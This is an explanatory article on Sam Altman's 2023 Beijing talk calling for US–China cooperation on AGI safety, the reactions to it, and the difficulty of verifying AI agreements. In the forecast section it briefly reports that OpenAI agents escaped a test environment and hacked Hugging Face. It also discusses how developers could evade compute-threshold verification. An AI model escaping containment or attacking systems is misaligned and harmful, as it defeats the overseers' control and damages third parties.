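# Sam Altman's 2023 Beijing talk on AGI safety and US–China cooperation

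## What Altman said in Beijing in June 2023

On 10 June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American company OpenAI, spoke by video link to an artificial intelligence (AI) conference in Beijing. He predicted that AI might surpass human experts in nearly every field within a decade. He called for international rules, with some means of checking that powerful AI is developed safely, and asked Chinese researchers to help make such systems do what people intend. The timing was awkward because the US government had been restricting China's access to advanced computer chips for eight months and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

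### The setting

That product was ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text. Its release in late 2022 set off a rush into AI in China as well as in Silicon Valley. Altman's tour the following May and June covered 25 cities in 22 countries in four weeks, according to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023). In London, Fortune China (2023) reported, the queue for a 985-seat lecture hall ran up several flights of stairs and into the street. During the London stop, Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if a proposed AI law passed, which led to a quarrel with European regulators, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). The day before the Beijing speech, he was in Seoul, where he also called for international regulation.

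Altman and OpenAI had expressed similar views before the Beijing talk. In May, Altman had joined hundreds of industry leaders in signing a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI had also written in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on its website, that it hoped for a worldwide discussion of how to govern very advanced systems, how to distribute their benefits fairly, and how to share access to them. The post also cited a clause in the company's charter about helping other organisations to advance safety, instead of racing them, in the late stages of development, and the passage does not limit the clause to American organisations.

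The audience was new. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that developers need for large AI models. ChatGPT was unavailable in China for reasons on both sides. Bloomberg pointed to the Chinese data and censorship laws that had long shut out Google and Facebook. OpenAI also did not offer the service there and restricted access in Hong Kong, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, although some users in mainland China got around the block. ETCentric also cited a Wall Street Journal estimate that China was one to two years behind the United States in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and relied on American innovations.

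The host was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory founded in 2018 that was among the first in China to develop large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Sources disagree about how close BAAI is to the state. The Communist Party newspaper Global Times called it a private non-profit in *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), while Bloomberg reported that the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's local government support it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading Chinese researchers, calls it "state-backed", which seems the better description. It also fits the conference, where a vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, and a deputy mayor of Beijing, Yu Yingjie, spoke at the opening ceremony, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI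 annual conference*. Altman spoke the next day, mainly to scientists. Wu later led the Chinese delegation to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in Britain, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, some of them online. The foreign speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and two prominent advocates of AI safety, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT. Researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta also took part. The Chinese participants included senior academics such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and speakers from Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. The US government had blacklisted Huawei and iFlytek. Its stated reason for blacklisting iFlytek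 was that the company had helped with surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, according to TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations*.

Altman opened the forum on AI safety and alignment on the second day. Advance publicity billed the talk as his first speech to a Chinese audience, according to Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023). The publicity also listed a conversation between Russell and Yao after Altman's talk, and Hinton as the closing speaker.

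Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, unlike a chess or translation program, which does only one kind. People use the term loosely, and Altman used a demanding definition, systems better than experts in nearly every field. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Making a system more capable does not ensure this, because a more capable system with the wrong aim will pursue that aim more effectively. OpenAI does not treat alignment and building more capable systems as separate lines of work. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company argued that its best safety work had come from studying its most capable models, but added that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress.

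### The talk

Altman appeared on a large screen in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, to loud applause. This account follows the order of the talk given in *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary by Synced, a publication that covers Chinese and international AI. He began with impressions from the tour and then distinguished the problems of existing AI from those of future AI. He said that most of the world's attention had gone to the existing problems. They were serious and needed more work, but given the progress so far, he was confident that people would solve them. He focused his talk on the future problems.

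Altman said AGI systems might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within the next decade and could eventually produce more than some of the largest companies do. He said the AI revolution would create shared wealth and could dramatically raise everyone's standard of living. *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023), a Global Times report from the day of the speech, quotes him as saying, "We must manage the risk together in order to get there."

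Altman was asking China to help manage AI, which he expected both countries to keep building, and he offered the shared wealth from it as the reason to help. If AI brought only danger, the natural request to a rival would be to stop building it.

Synced's account of the dangers is general. Altman spoke of increasingly powerful AI systems and a critical need for countries to cooperate in handling them. Bloomberg quoted him as saying, "The stakes for global cooperation have never been higher". He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as an example of the world cooperating on a dangerous technology.

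The two countries best placed to build AGI were on bad terms, and Altman responded by appealing to history. He said that great powers "may have their share of differences", now as before, but that they had found ways to cooperate even in the hardest times. Global Times printed two versions of this last point. In its report from the day of the speech, great powers "have found ways to cooperate on what matters". In its longer article a day later, they "have always found ways to cooperate". The earlier wording is much easier to defend, because great powers have plainly not always cooperated, and the argument only requires that hostile governments have sometimes done so on a matter both thought vital. Even then, the precedent only shows that a deal is possible. Altman could do little more than hope that Beijing and Washington would come to see AGI as that kind of matter, and he expressed it as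 a hope that everyone could agree on AGI safety as "one of the most important areas for us to find common ground".

He next turned to AI governance, where he thought cooperation could start, according to MLex's *OpenAI CEO calls for China contribution in global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023). He proposed that countries set international norms and standards through a process open to all of them, so that the same guidelines apply everywhere. He also proposed that they work together to build trust, in a verifiable way, that developers of increasingly powerful systems are proceeding safely. Without verification, standards would be of little use between two governments that do not take each other's word, because neither could check whether the other's developers were following them.

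The press did not handle this part of the speech well. The same-day Global Times report puts a full stop before "In a verifiable way", which attaches the phrase to the next sentence, where Altman said he had no illusions that this would be easy. Synced's paraphrase attaches it to the building of trust, where it makes sense. The 11 June Global Times article replaced both the phrase and the admission of difficulty with an ellipsis. Someone who read only that article would think Altman had asked for trust, without learning that he had asked for a way of checking.

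Altman proposed starting with the international scientific and technical community. He wanted mechanisms for more openness about technical advances in AGI safety, so that researchers who discover something about safety share it more widely. He said this sharing should respect intellectual property rights. A company could accept that without giving away its models, which presumably made it easier for the head of OpenAI to propose. He expected such cooperation to lead to more investment in alignment research, and described some of OpenAI's work in the field, including the use of AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. He applied a Chinese proverb to the whole effort, "a journey of a thousand miles begins with a single step".

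In the question session that followed, Altman said that OpenAI would try to make a GPT-5 at some point, "but not anytime soon", and that he hoped the company would one day return to robotics, which it had worked on in its early years. He said OpenAI meant to release more open-source models but named no model or date. Two weeks earlier in London, he had warned that open-source development lets users remove a model's safeguards. He also said that developers needed to understand what users want in different countries and cultures, and that this would require far more input than they had.

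Altman's widely reported remark that "China has some of the best AI talent in the world" also came from this session, near the end if Synced has the order right. In Bloomberg's fuller quotation, it is part of an argument that alignment for advanced systems is difficult and so "requires the best minds from around the world", many of whom are in China. In headlines, it reads as a compliment to the hosts. TechHQ reported that he also told the audience, "I really hope Chinese AI researchers will make great contributions here."

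### The ten-year forecast

The urgency of everything Altman asked for comes from his forecast that AGI systems may surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within the next decade. Global Times quotes only those four words directly and paraphrases the rest, including "may". Given that "may", Altman will not strictly have been wrong if no such systems exist by June 2033. The remark about outproducing large companies gives no date, only "eventually". The forecast is about expertise, and does not require machines to have wishes of their own or to slip out of human control.

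Speakers at the same conference disagreed about how near such systems were. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told the audience the day before that "We are nowhere near reaching human level intelligence". PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) includes a rough transcript of his talk. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old learns to load a dishwasher in minutes, while machines that could pass law exams could do neither reliably. He also gave a mathematical argument based on the fact that a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.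 With an error rate of one per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens less than once in 20,000. LeCun concluded that the approach needed to be redesigned around systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan accordingly. Nobody had yet built such a system, and he thought that making it work would probably take a long time.

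The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions. LeCun openly stated that he was assuming errors are independent. The formula does not describe a model that rechecks its work and corrects mistakes, as later models that reason at length before answering routinely do. His point about the physical world does not depend on the formula.

Hinton, who had recently left Google, closed the forum that Altman had opened, and his views were much closer to Altman's. He had come to think that artificial networks might soon surpass human intelligence, and that superintelligent systems "may happen much faster than I used to think". He was more pessimistic than Altman, though, because he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a much more intelligent one.

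Huang Tiejun, the head of BAAI, has given a later date. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang wrote in 2015 that he expected AGI around 2045. His estimate was roughly the same in 2024, when he said that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as humans do and do anything humans can do, orders of magnitude faster. The 2045 date is twelve years after the end of Altman's decade. Some of the gap is probably due to different definitions, since a machine that has human-like perception and can do *anything* a person can has to meet a higher standard than one that beats experts in most fields. Huang was still concerned about the risks, and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced.

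Altman's estimates have since become earlier, or at least bolder. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, was possible within "a few thousand days" (Morris, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, 2024). Three thousand days from then is December 2032, just within the decade he had named in Beijing, but he was now describing a more demanding achievement. A year later he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), and rival AI executives were naming even earlier dates.

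By December 2026, three and a half years into the decade it covers, the forecast already looks cautious in some fields. Speaking in India in February 2026, Altman said AI systems had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and producing new results in theoretical physics (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but that matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because anyone competent can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it. Mathematics also requires long chains of reasoning in which a single wrong step can ruin the whole, which is the sort of work LeCun's formula implied AI could not do.

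In July 2026 Altman went further and said that the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. He said the change begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed in an interview published by Fortune China (2026). The immediate background was that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Jackson granted that escaping from a closed test environment is part of what people mean by the singularity. But he said the singularity also involves AI setting its own goals and being able to keep itself going, and that neither had happened, since the models were still carrying out tasks people had given them and OpenAI could still switch them off. This is a fair objection to the July claim, but it is weak against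 Altman's Beijing claim, which was about expertise, because a system can outdo every human expert in a field while doing only what it is told.

Altman's own description of AI models two months later is a better measure of how far they still have to go. He told Axios that they were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026), which is still some way short of the "nearly every" in his Beijing forecast. At a preview of OpenAI's next model, Astra, he said he expected it to be the first that "invents new things in a way that matters". With six and a half years left, the forecast looks more likely than not to come true for work done with text, symbols and code. It is harder to judge for work that depends on hands and eyes, where LeCun's dishwasher is still a reasonable test, and Altman never said whether his "domains" included such work. He also told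 Axios that he now expected progress in alignment and safety to set the pace of AI development. If he is right, when the forecast comes true depends partly on the research he had asked China to help with.

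## How people in the United States and China responded

American reporters mostly covered the talk neutrally. The attacks came from conservative websites and a witness in the US Senate, who objected more to the people Altman wanted to work with than to his proposals. In China, nearly every recorded response was friendly, but most of the records come from the hosts or state-run media.

### The American press

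Bloomberg opened with Altman's view that China should help shape AI's guardrails and passed no judgement on it. It also reported that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had named BAAI, the host, as one of three frontrunners in AI innovation. Karen Hao's Wall Street Journal report on the talk, which ETCentric summarised, described the conference as one of China's most prominent meeting places for Chinese and Western researchers. Will Knight of Wired welcomed the talk but wrote that warnings from AI executives can feel hollow.

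Breitbart, a right-wing news site, called Altman's talk a "deal with the devil" and stressed that the blacklisted firms Huawei and iFlytek had speakers at the conference. NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media, attacked what Altman had said. Its article *WHAT?* (2023) asked why American engineers should cooperate with engineers from a country that censors the internet, and whether a government that puts Uyghurs in camps might have "a warped conception of human dignity". The question has some force, because a successful alignment method would work for a censor too. The article also mocked Altman's idea of using AI to supervise AI, comparing it to having Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, police itself. That objection would apply equally to a project with no Chinese members. The article ended by urging readers to contact OpenAI, and HotAir's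 *OpenAI CEO pushes for "global cooperation" with CCP on AI* (2023) repeated its opening almost word for word the next day.

The NewsBusters attack is also one of the better records of the talk, quoting Altman's ten-year forecast at greater length than Global Times did. There, he asked the audience to "imagine a world in the next decade" in which AGI systems surpass human expertise. This wording is less definite than a prediction or most of the headlines.

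### In Congress

On 13 June, three days after the talk, a Senate subcommittee on human rights held a hearing on AI. Geoffrey Cain, a journalist and senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was one of the witnesses. He says that China threw him out in 2017 while he was researching a book on surveillance in Xinjiang. *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism* (Cain 2023) begins with Altman's speech and calls it "a curious and mind-boggling call to action". Cain wrote that the Chinese state had used facial recognition, voice recognition and police cameras to persecute Uyghurs on a vast scale. He added that executives of Huawei and iFlytek, which had helped the state do this, had spoken at the same conference as Altman, and that Altman had "better figure out who he's working with".

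Cain did not name the executives or describe their part in the surveillance, and appearing at the same conference as someone does not mean working with them. His better evidence was Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which he said trained many of the people who went on to found or run SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, companies that later came under US sanctions. The example is worrying for anyone proposing more openness between researchers because Microsoft presumably did not intend this outcome. Altman had proposed sharing only safety findings, so the example counts against his proposal only if safety research also helps people build more capable systems. OpenAI's view that safety and capability work go together suggests that it sometimes would.

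Cain wanted AI talent and standards to flow towards the United States and its allies. He suggested that Congress consider prison terms for American executives who help develop any form of AI with a Chinese partner, where the Communist Party would probably use it for repression. But he also wanted Washington to pursue AI standards through United Nations bodies, and he cited with approval a 2021 agreement on AI ethics that 193 countries had adopted at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. China was among them, but the United States was not, having left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

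No known statement by a member of Congress or a US official names the talk. The closest is a Senate floor speech by Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the subcommittee's senior Republican, the day after the hearing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn (2023) cited Cain's reporting on surveillance but did not mention Altman. She said the United States must lead in setting AI standards rather than cede that role to Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. Altman had asked for standards that all countries would help write, so her position conflicted with his, whether or not she had his speech in mind. Axios (2023) reported before the hearing that she would also warn that regulating AI out of existence would guarantee China the lead.

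Specialists on China noticed the talk and responded more favorably. Trivium China's *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023), a briefing from a firm that follows Chinese policy, presented it on 12 June as a sign that technology leaders on both sides of the Pacific wanted more cooperation. Eight months later, an article in The Diplomat (2024) argued for new academic exchanges on technical safety, quoting Altman's remark about needing the best minds from around the world.

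### Was there a race to win?

Whether Washington would listen to Altman depended partly on how it saw China's progress, which Americans were already arguing about before he spoke. On 6 June Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published an essay ridiculing the fear that AI would kill people. Andreessen (2023) argued that the greater danger was China coming to dominate AI. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could, and The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarised his goal as global dominance for Western AI. That plan has no obvious place for rules agreed with Beijing.

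The essay also attacked people in Altman's position. Andreessen borrowed an old story from economics about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction while bootleggers supported the ban because it was good for business. He argued that in AI, the Baptists are the people who sincerely worry about the technology, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation shut out their competitors. He too had an interest, since the competitors shut out would include start-ups of the kind his firm backs. By July he was saying that his conversations with policymakers in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*).

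In May, less than four weeks before his Beijing talk, Altman warned the Senate that one danger of regulation was that it could slow American industry so much that China or someone else got ahead. Fox News reported that Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, responded to the testimony by naming two risks. The "overall risk" was that China would win the AI race and export its system of political control, and the other was that people would lose control of the technology. Altman's Beijing talk was about the risk of losing control, and in it he asked for help from China, which Gallagher saw as the other risk.

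Jenny Xiao, Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner, who was then a member of OpenAI's board, thought the race was much less close than people in Washington supposed. In *The Illusion Of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs that June, they wrote that Chinese researchers had told them China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Chinese laboratories also depended on American chips. Of the Chinese models whose hardware the three could identify, 17 used chips from the American firm Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones. Censorship made development harder, because developers had only crude ways of controlling what a model wrote, and a mistake about a forbidden subject could have serious consequences. One Chinese chief executive joked to them that the country's models could not even count to ten, because that would mean saying eight and nine,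 and 89 recalls the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

BAAI, which hosted Altman, was among their examples. Its WuDao 2.0 model impressed Forbes in 2021 because it had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but that count was inflated because WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models. In 2022 a Google researcher found that BAAI had published a long survey paper with large sections copied from other people's work.

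The three authors argued that Congress could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. They compared the fear of Chinese AI to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials made policy on exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength. The implications for Altman's proposal are more mixed. A country with a comfortable lead has room to negotiate and to slow down for safety, but it also has less need of the other side's help. Altman's praise for China's researchers is still fairly consistent with the article, because most of the obstacles it describes (scarce chips, censorship, a weak economy) can affect talented people too.

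Others worried about the race itself. Three days before the talk, the journalist Robert Wright argued that a cold war between the two AI powers was "a recipe for apocalypse". His article, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023), started from Altman's warnings to the Senate and also ran in the Washington Post. A week earlier, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, had promoted a Foreign Affairs article arguing that Beijing's haste had invited disaster before and that its rush to develop AI might do so again. That argument supports talking to Chinese developers about safety at least as well as it supports the hawkish case for avoiding them, since an accident with a powerful system might affect other countries.

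### The charge of self-interest

An article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted made the same charge as Andreessen, specifically about the Beijing talk. It called the appeal to China the latest step in Altman's "quest to convince the world to regulate his industry" and said he was "presumably" after rules that would benefit OpenAI. This was a guess, but it can be roughly tested against his behaviour in Europe a few weeks earlier.

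On 24 May Altman said in London that the EU's draft AI Act would be "over-regulating". He told Reuters that OpenAI would comply if it could, "and if we can't, we'll cease operating", because there were technical limits to what was possible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*. Two days later he wrote that the company had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, responded to the threat by saying that European politicians would not be "blackmailed by American companies" (The Decoder, 2023). Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the drafting in the Parliament, told Reuters that he did not expect anyone to water the rules down soon, according to Daily Sabah.

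Altman toured the world asking for regulation, but he also made a threat over the European draft. Both actions fit a preference for rules on future systems over rules on the product OpenAI was already selling. He made the same distinction in Beijing, where he passed quickly over existing AI to talk about AGI. This was convenient for OpenAI, but someone who sincerely believed that future systems were the dangerous ones would have said the same things, so we cannot tell from the European episode whether he was sincere.

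Altman answered the charge on 22 June at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. Asked whether his position had to do with OpenAI's profits, he denied it and said he had enough money, according to unwire.hk (2023). Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI CEO* (2023) adds that he said he was motivated by wanting to be useful and to work on something important. These replies address personal greed but not the more serious suspicion that he wanted his company to win, since a chief executive can want that without caring about money.

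A commercial motive is harder to find in China's case, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. If the company expected regulation at home, it would still benefit from having its Chinese rivals face the same rules. But most people who favour regulation would also want the rules to cover those rivals, and a proposal can be good even if it benefits the company making it.

His later record gives some support to both readings. In May 2025, at a Senate hearing about beating China, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI, Fortune (2025) reported. A year later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led world governance body for AI with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

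### China

The talk reached far more people in China than the audience in the hall. According to Longport, one outlet planned to stream it on Weibo and WeChat, two of the country's largest social platforms. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, carried Bloomberg's report the same day. Li wrote in *OpenAI CEO*, an article for the trade publication JW Insights, that the speech had drawn wide attention in China's technology industries, though most of the article repeats Bloomberg. Such interest was normal, as Bit Wise (2024) noted in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that Chinese media quickly translate and analyse interviews with Altman and other prominent Western figures.

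It is harder to know what the audience thought of Altman's argument. Synced and Global Times mention applause, but it came when he appeared on the screen, before he made his argument, so it shows only that he was famous and welcome.

Zhang Hongjiang, the chair of BAAI, praised Altman and said that smarter models can be safer. There was some evidence for this in 2023, since Altman said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was also better aligned with human values. But Zhang had an incentive to hold this view because his laboratory builds models, and his remark did not address Altman's worry about a very capable system with the wrong aim. Zhang did act on his interest in safety that October, when he signed a statement with Chinese and Western scientists calling for coordinated global action on AI safety, according to Tsinghua AIR, a research institute in Beijing.

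Global Times used the talk for political purposes. Its article of 11 June contrasted Altman's call for cooperation with American "decoupling", the effort to separate the two countries' technology industries, and presented US chip restrictions as an obstacle to cooperation. It quoted Max Tegmark of MIT welcoming "Chinese wisdom and leadership" on AI, but did not mention that Chinese users could not get ChatGPT. The article gave the impression that foreign scientists were on China's side and that only politicians in Washington were blocking cooperation.

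The same article contains the most sceptical Chinese comment on the prospects for Altman's plan. Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said that geopolitical tension could make it hard to agree on an international rule, although some cooperation might be possible in certain areas. He blamed countries that build "high walls", which fitted the newspaper's line, but his doubt was reasonable and his view was more cautious than Altman's appeal to history.

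People on every side also used China's draft rules for chatbots, published that April, as evidence for what they already believed. Global Times cited them as proof of China's commitment to regulating AI. NewsBusters and Cain pointed to the requirement that chatbots reflect "socialist core values", and Toner, Xiao and Ding counted the rules among the burdens holding Chinese developers back. These readings are compatible, because a government can be serious about controlling AI while mainly wanting to control what it writes.

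The opening-day speech by Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science, is a better guide to official priorities. According to a Chinese press report translated in CSIS's *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*, he said that ChatGPT had brought general AI closer and would lead to a new industrial revolution. He expected it to change how people divide up work, create new kinds of business and raise productivity. He said that countries with advantages in computing power, algorithms and data might gain the capacity for future development. He thought that new forms of machine intelligence, including superintelligence, would become more valuable and more disruptive. The highlights given in the report are overwhelmingly about growth, though he may have said more about danger than it records.

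Wu ended by calling for stronger international cooperation and "open sharing". Altman had also called for sharing, but he meant findings about safety. Sharing the technology itself would have helped China much more, because it was under American export controls. At the same conference, BAAI released its new WuDao 3.0 models as open source, and its head, Huang Tiejun, said that no single institution or company should monopolise large models.

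There is no known Chinese attack on the talk itself, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because a state-run newspaper had little reason to attack a guest whose message suited it. The friendly coverage does show that Chinese institutions close to the state were willing to discuss AGI safety publicly with an American company, which was useful to know for anyone hoping to negotiate.

Some Chinese writers doubted the premise. The commentary *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* ("What could a China–US dialogue on AI discuss?") said that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and that the idea of a superintelligence wiping out humanity had a touch of science fiction and romanticism. This directly challenges the nuclear comparison Altman had relied on, although the commentary does not mention him in its discussion of extinction. It still said that China and the United States,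 as the leading AI powers, had to take responsibility for governing the technology internationally.

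## The request for international rules and verification

Altman asked governments for common standards and verification. Common standards are fairly easy to agree to, because a government can sign a list of principles without changing much. Verification would require each government to let a rival inspect something it would rather keep private. Since 2023, Washington and Beijing have made a little progress on standards and almost none on verification.

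### How nuclear inspection works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Altman's example, relies on bookkeeping. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the agency, along with the sites that hold it. Inspectors visit the sites, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. To work out how much is missing, they add what came in during the period to what the site had at the start, then subtract what went out and what is there now. The answer is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes, so the inspectors check whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain. For plutonium, the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. If a discrepancy remains, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

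International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors caught a false declaration by North Korea but had no power to stop its nuclear programme. In 1992 their samples did not match the country's account of the plutonium it had produced, and the agency's board reported this to the Security Council the next year. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

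A more awkward problem with the comparison is that the IAEA mostly checks countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons, whereas Altman wanted a check on the two countries furthest ahead in AI. The United States and China are among the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and they do not have to accept full inspections. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases to count them.

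### What an AI inspector could count

Plutonium is hard to make, and nobody can copy it. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a file of parameters, also called weights, and a copy works as well as the original. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Even if inspectors sealed every copy they knew of, they could not be sure how many others existed.

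Chips are much more like plutonium. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore tend to start with counting chips and checking what they are used for.

The following example is an illustration and was not part of Altman's talk. Suppose two countries agree to notify each other of any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations (the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set the same threshold for reporting to the US government. Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that, partly because it spends time waiting for data. It does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run takes

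10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

At 86,400 seconds per day, the work takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites or the power company. A developer trying to evade the rules could use 2,900 chips for 1,000 days, but the model would be nearly three years behind by the time it was ready. Spreading the work over several smaller sites would probably be a better way to avoid detection.

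Counting chips does not reveal how they are being used, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods of checking this while protecting confidential information, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI development. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

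Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold because they let a developer build the same model with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil et al., 2024) estimated, using models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after the agreement in the example, a developer could match the 10²⁶ model with an eighth of the operations, using about 3,600 of the same chips for 100 days. The run would fall below the threshold, so nobody would have to report it. After four years, about 450 chips would be enough.

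The two countries could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to cover many more data centres, including those of universities and ordinary companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict some AI research as well as the size of training runs. The restricted research would include work that makes the agreement harder to verify. This deals with the problem, but the coalition would have to police ideas, which people can copy even more easily than weights.

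A threshold also measures size rather than safety, so the assurance Altman had asked for requires testing the models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compared such tests to crash tests for cars, but noted that AI tests in both countries are immature and mostly unstandardised. Models also change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities, so earlier tests may not cover everything a model can do.

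### What the two governments agreed

In October 2023, four months after Altman's talk, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, presumably with American chip controls in mind. Two weeks later, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit in Britain. The declaration addressed risks including cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The signatories agreed that the dangers were serious but set no binding standards and created no way to verify compliance.

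Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks solely about AI. They announced no commitments and no date for another meeting. The Americans had ruled out technical collaboration beforehand and wanted to discuss China's "misuse" of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. According to Singer, Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, said at the time that the real test of the talks would be whether they continued, and they did not continue for two years.

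Biden and Xi did reach one agreement in November 2024, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify the other's compliance because neither can see inside the other's command system. They were most likely able to agree anyway because neither wanted to give AI control of its arsenal.

Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. American officials hoped for a dedicated round before Xi's visit to Washington that September, and for a joint working group of officials with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). After long delays, AI was included in trade talks between Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI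 guardrails* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

The prospects for international rules looked poor before the September summit. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the first day of talks, he wrote that he and China both wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

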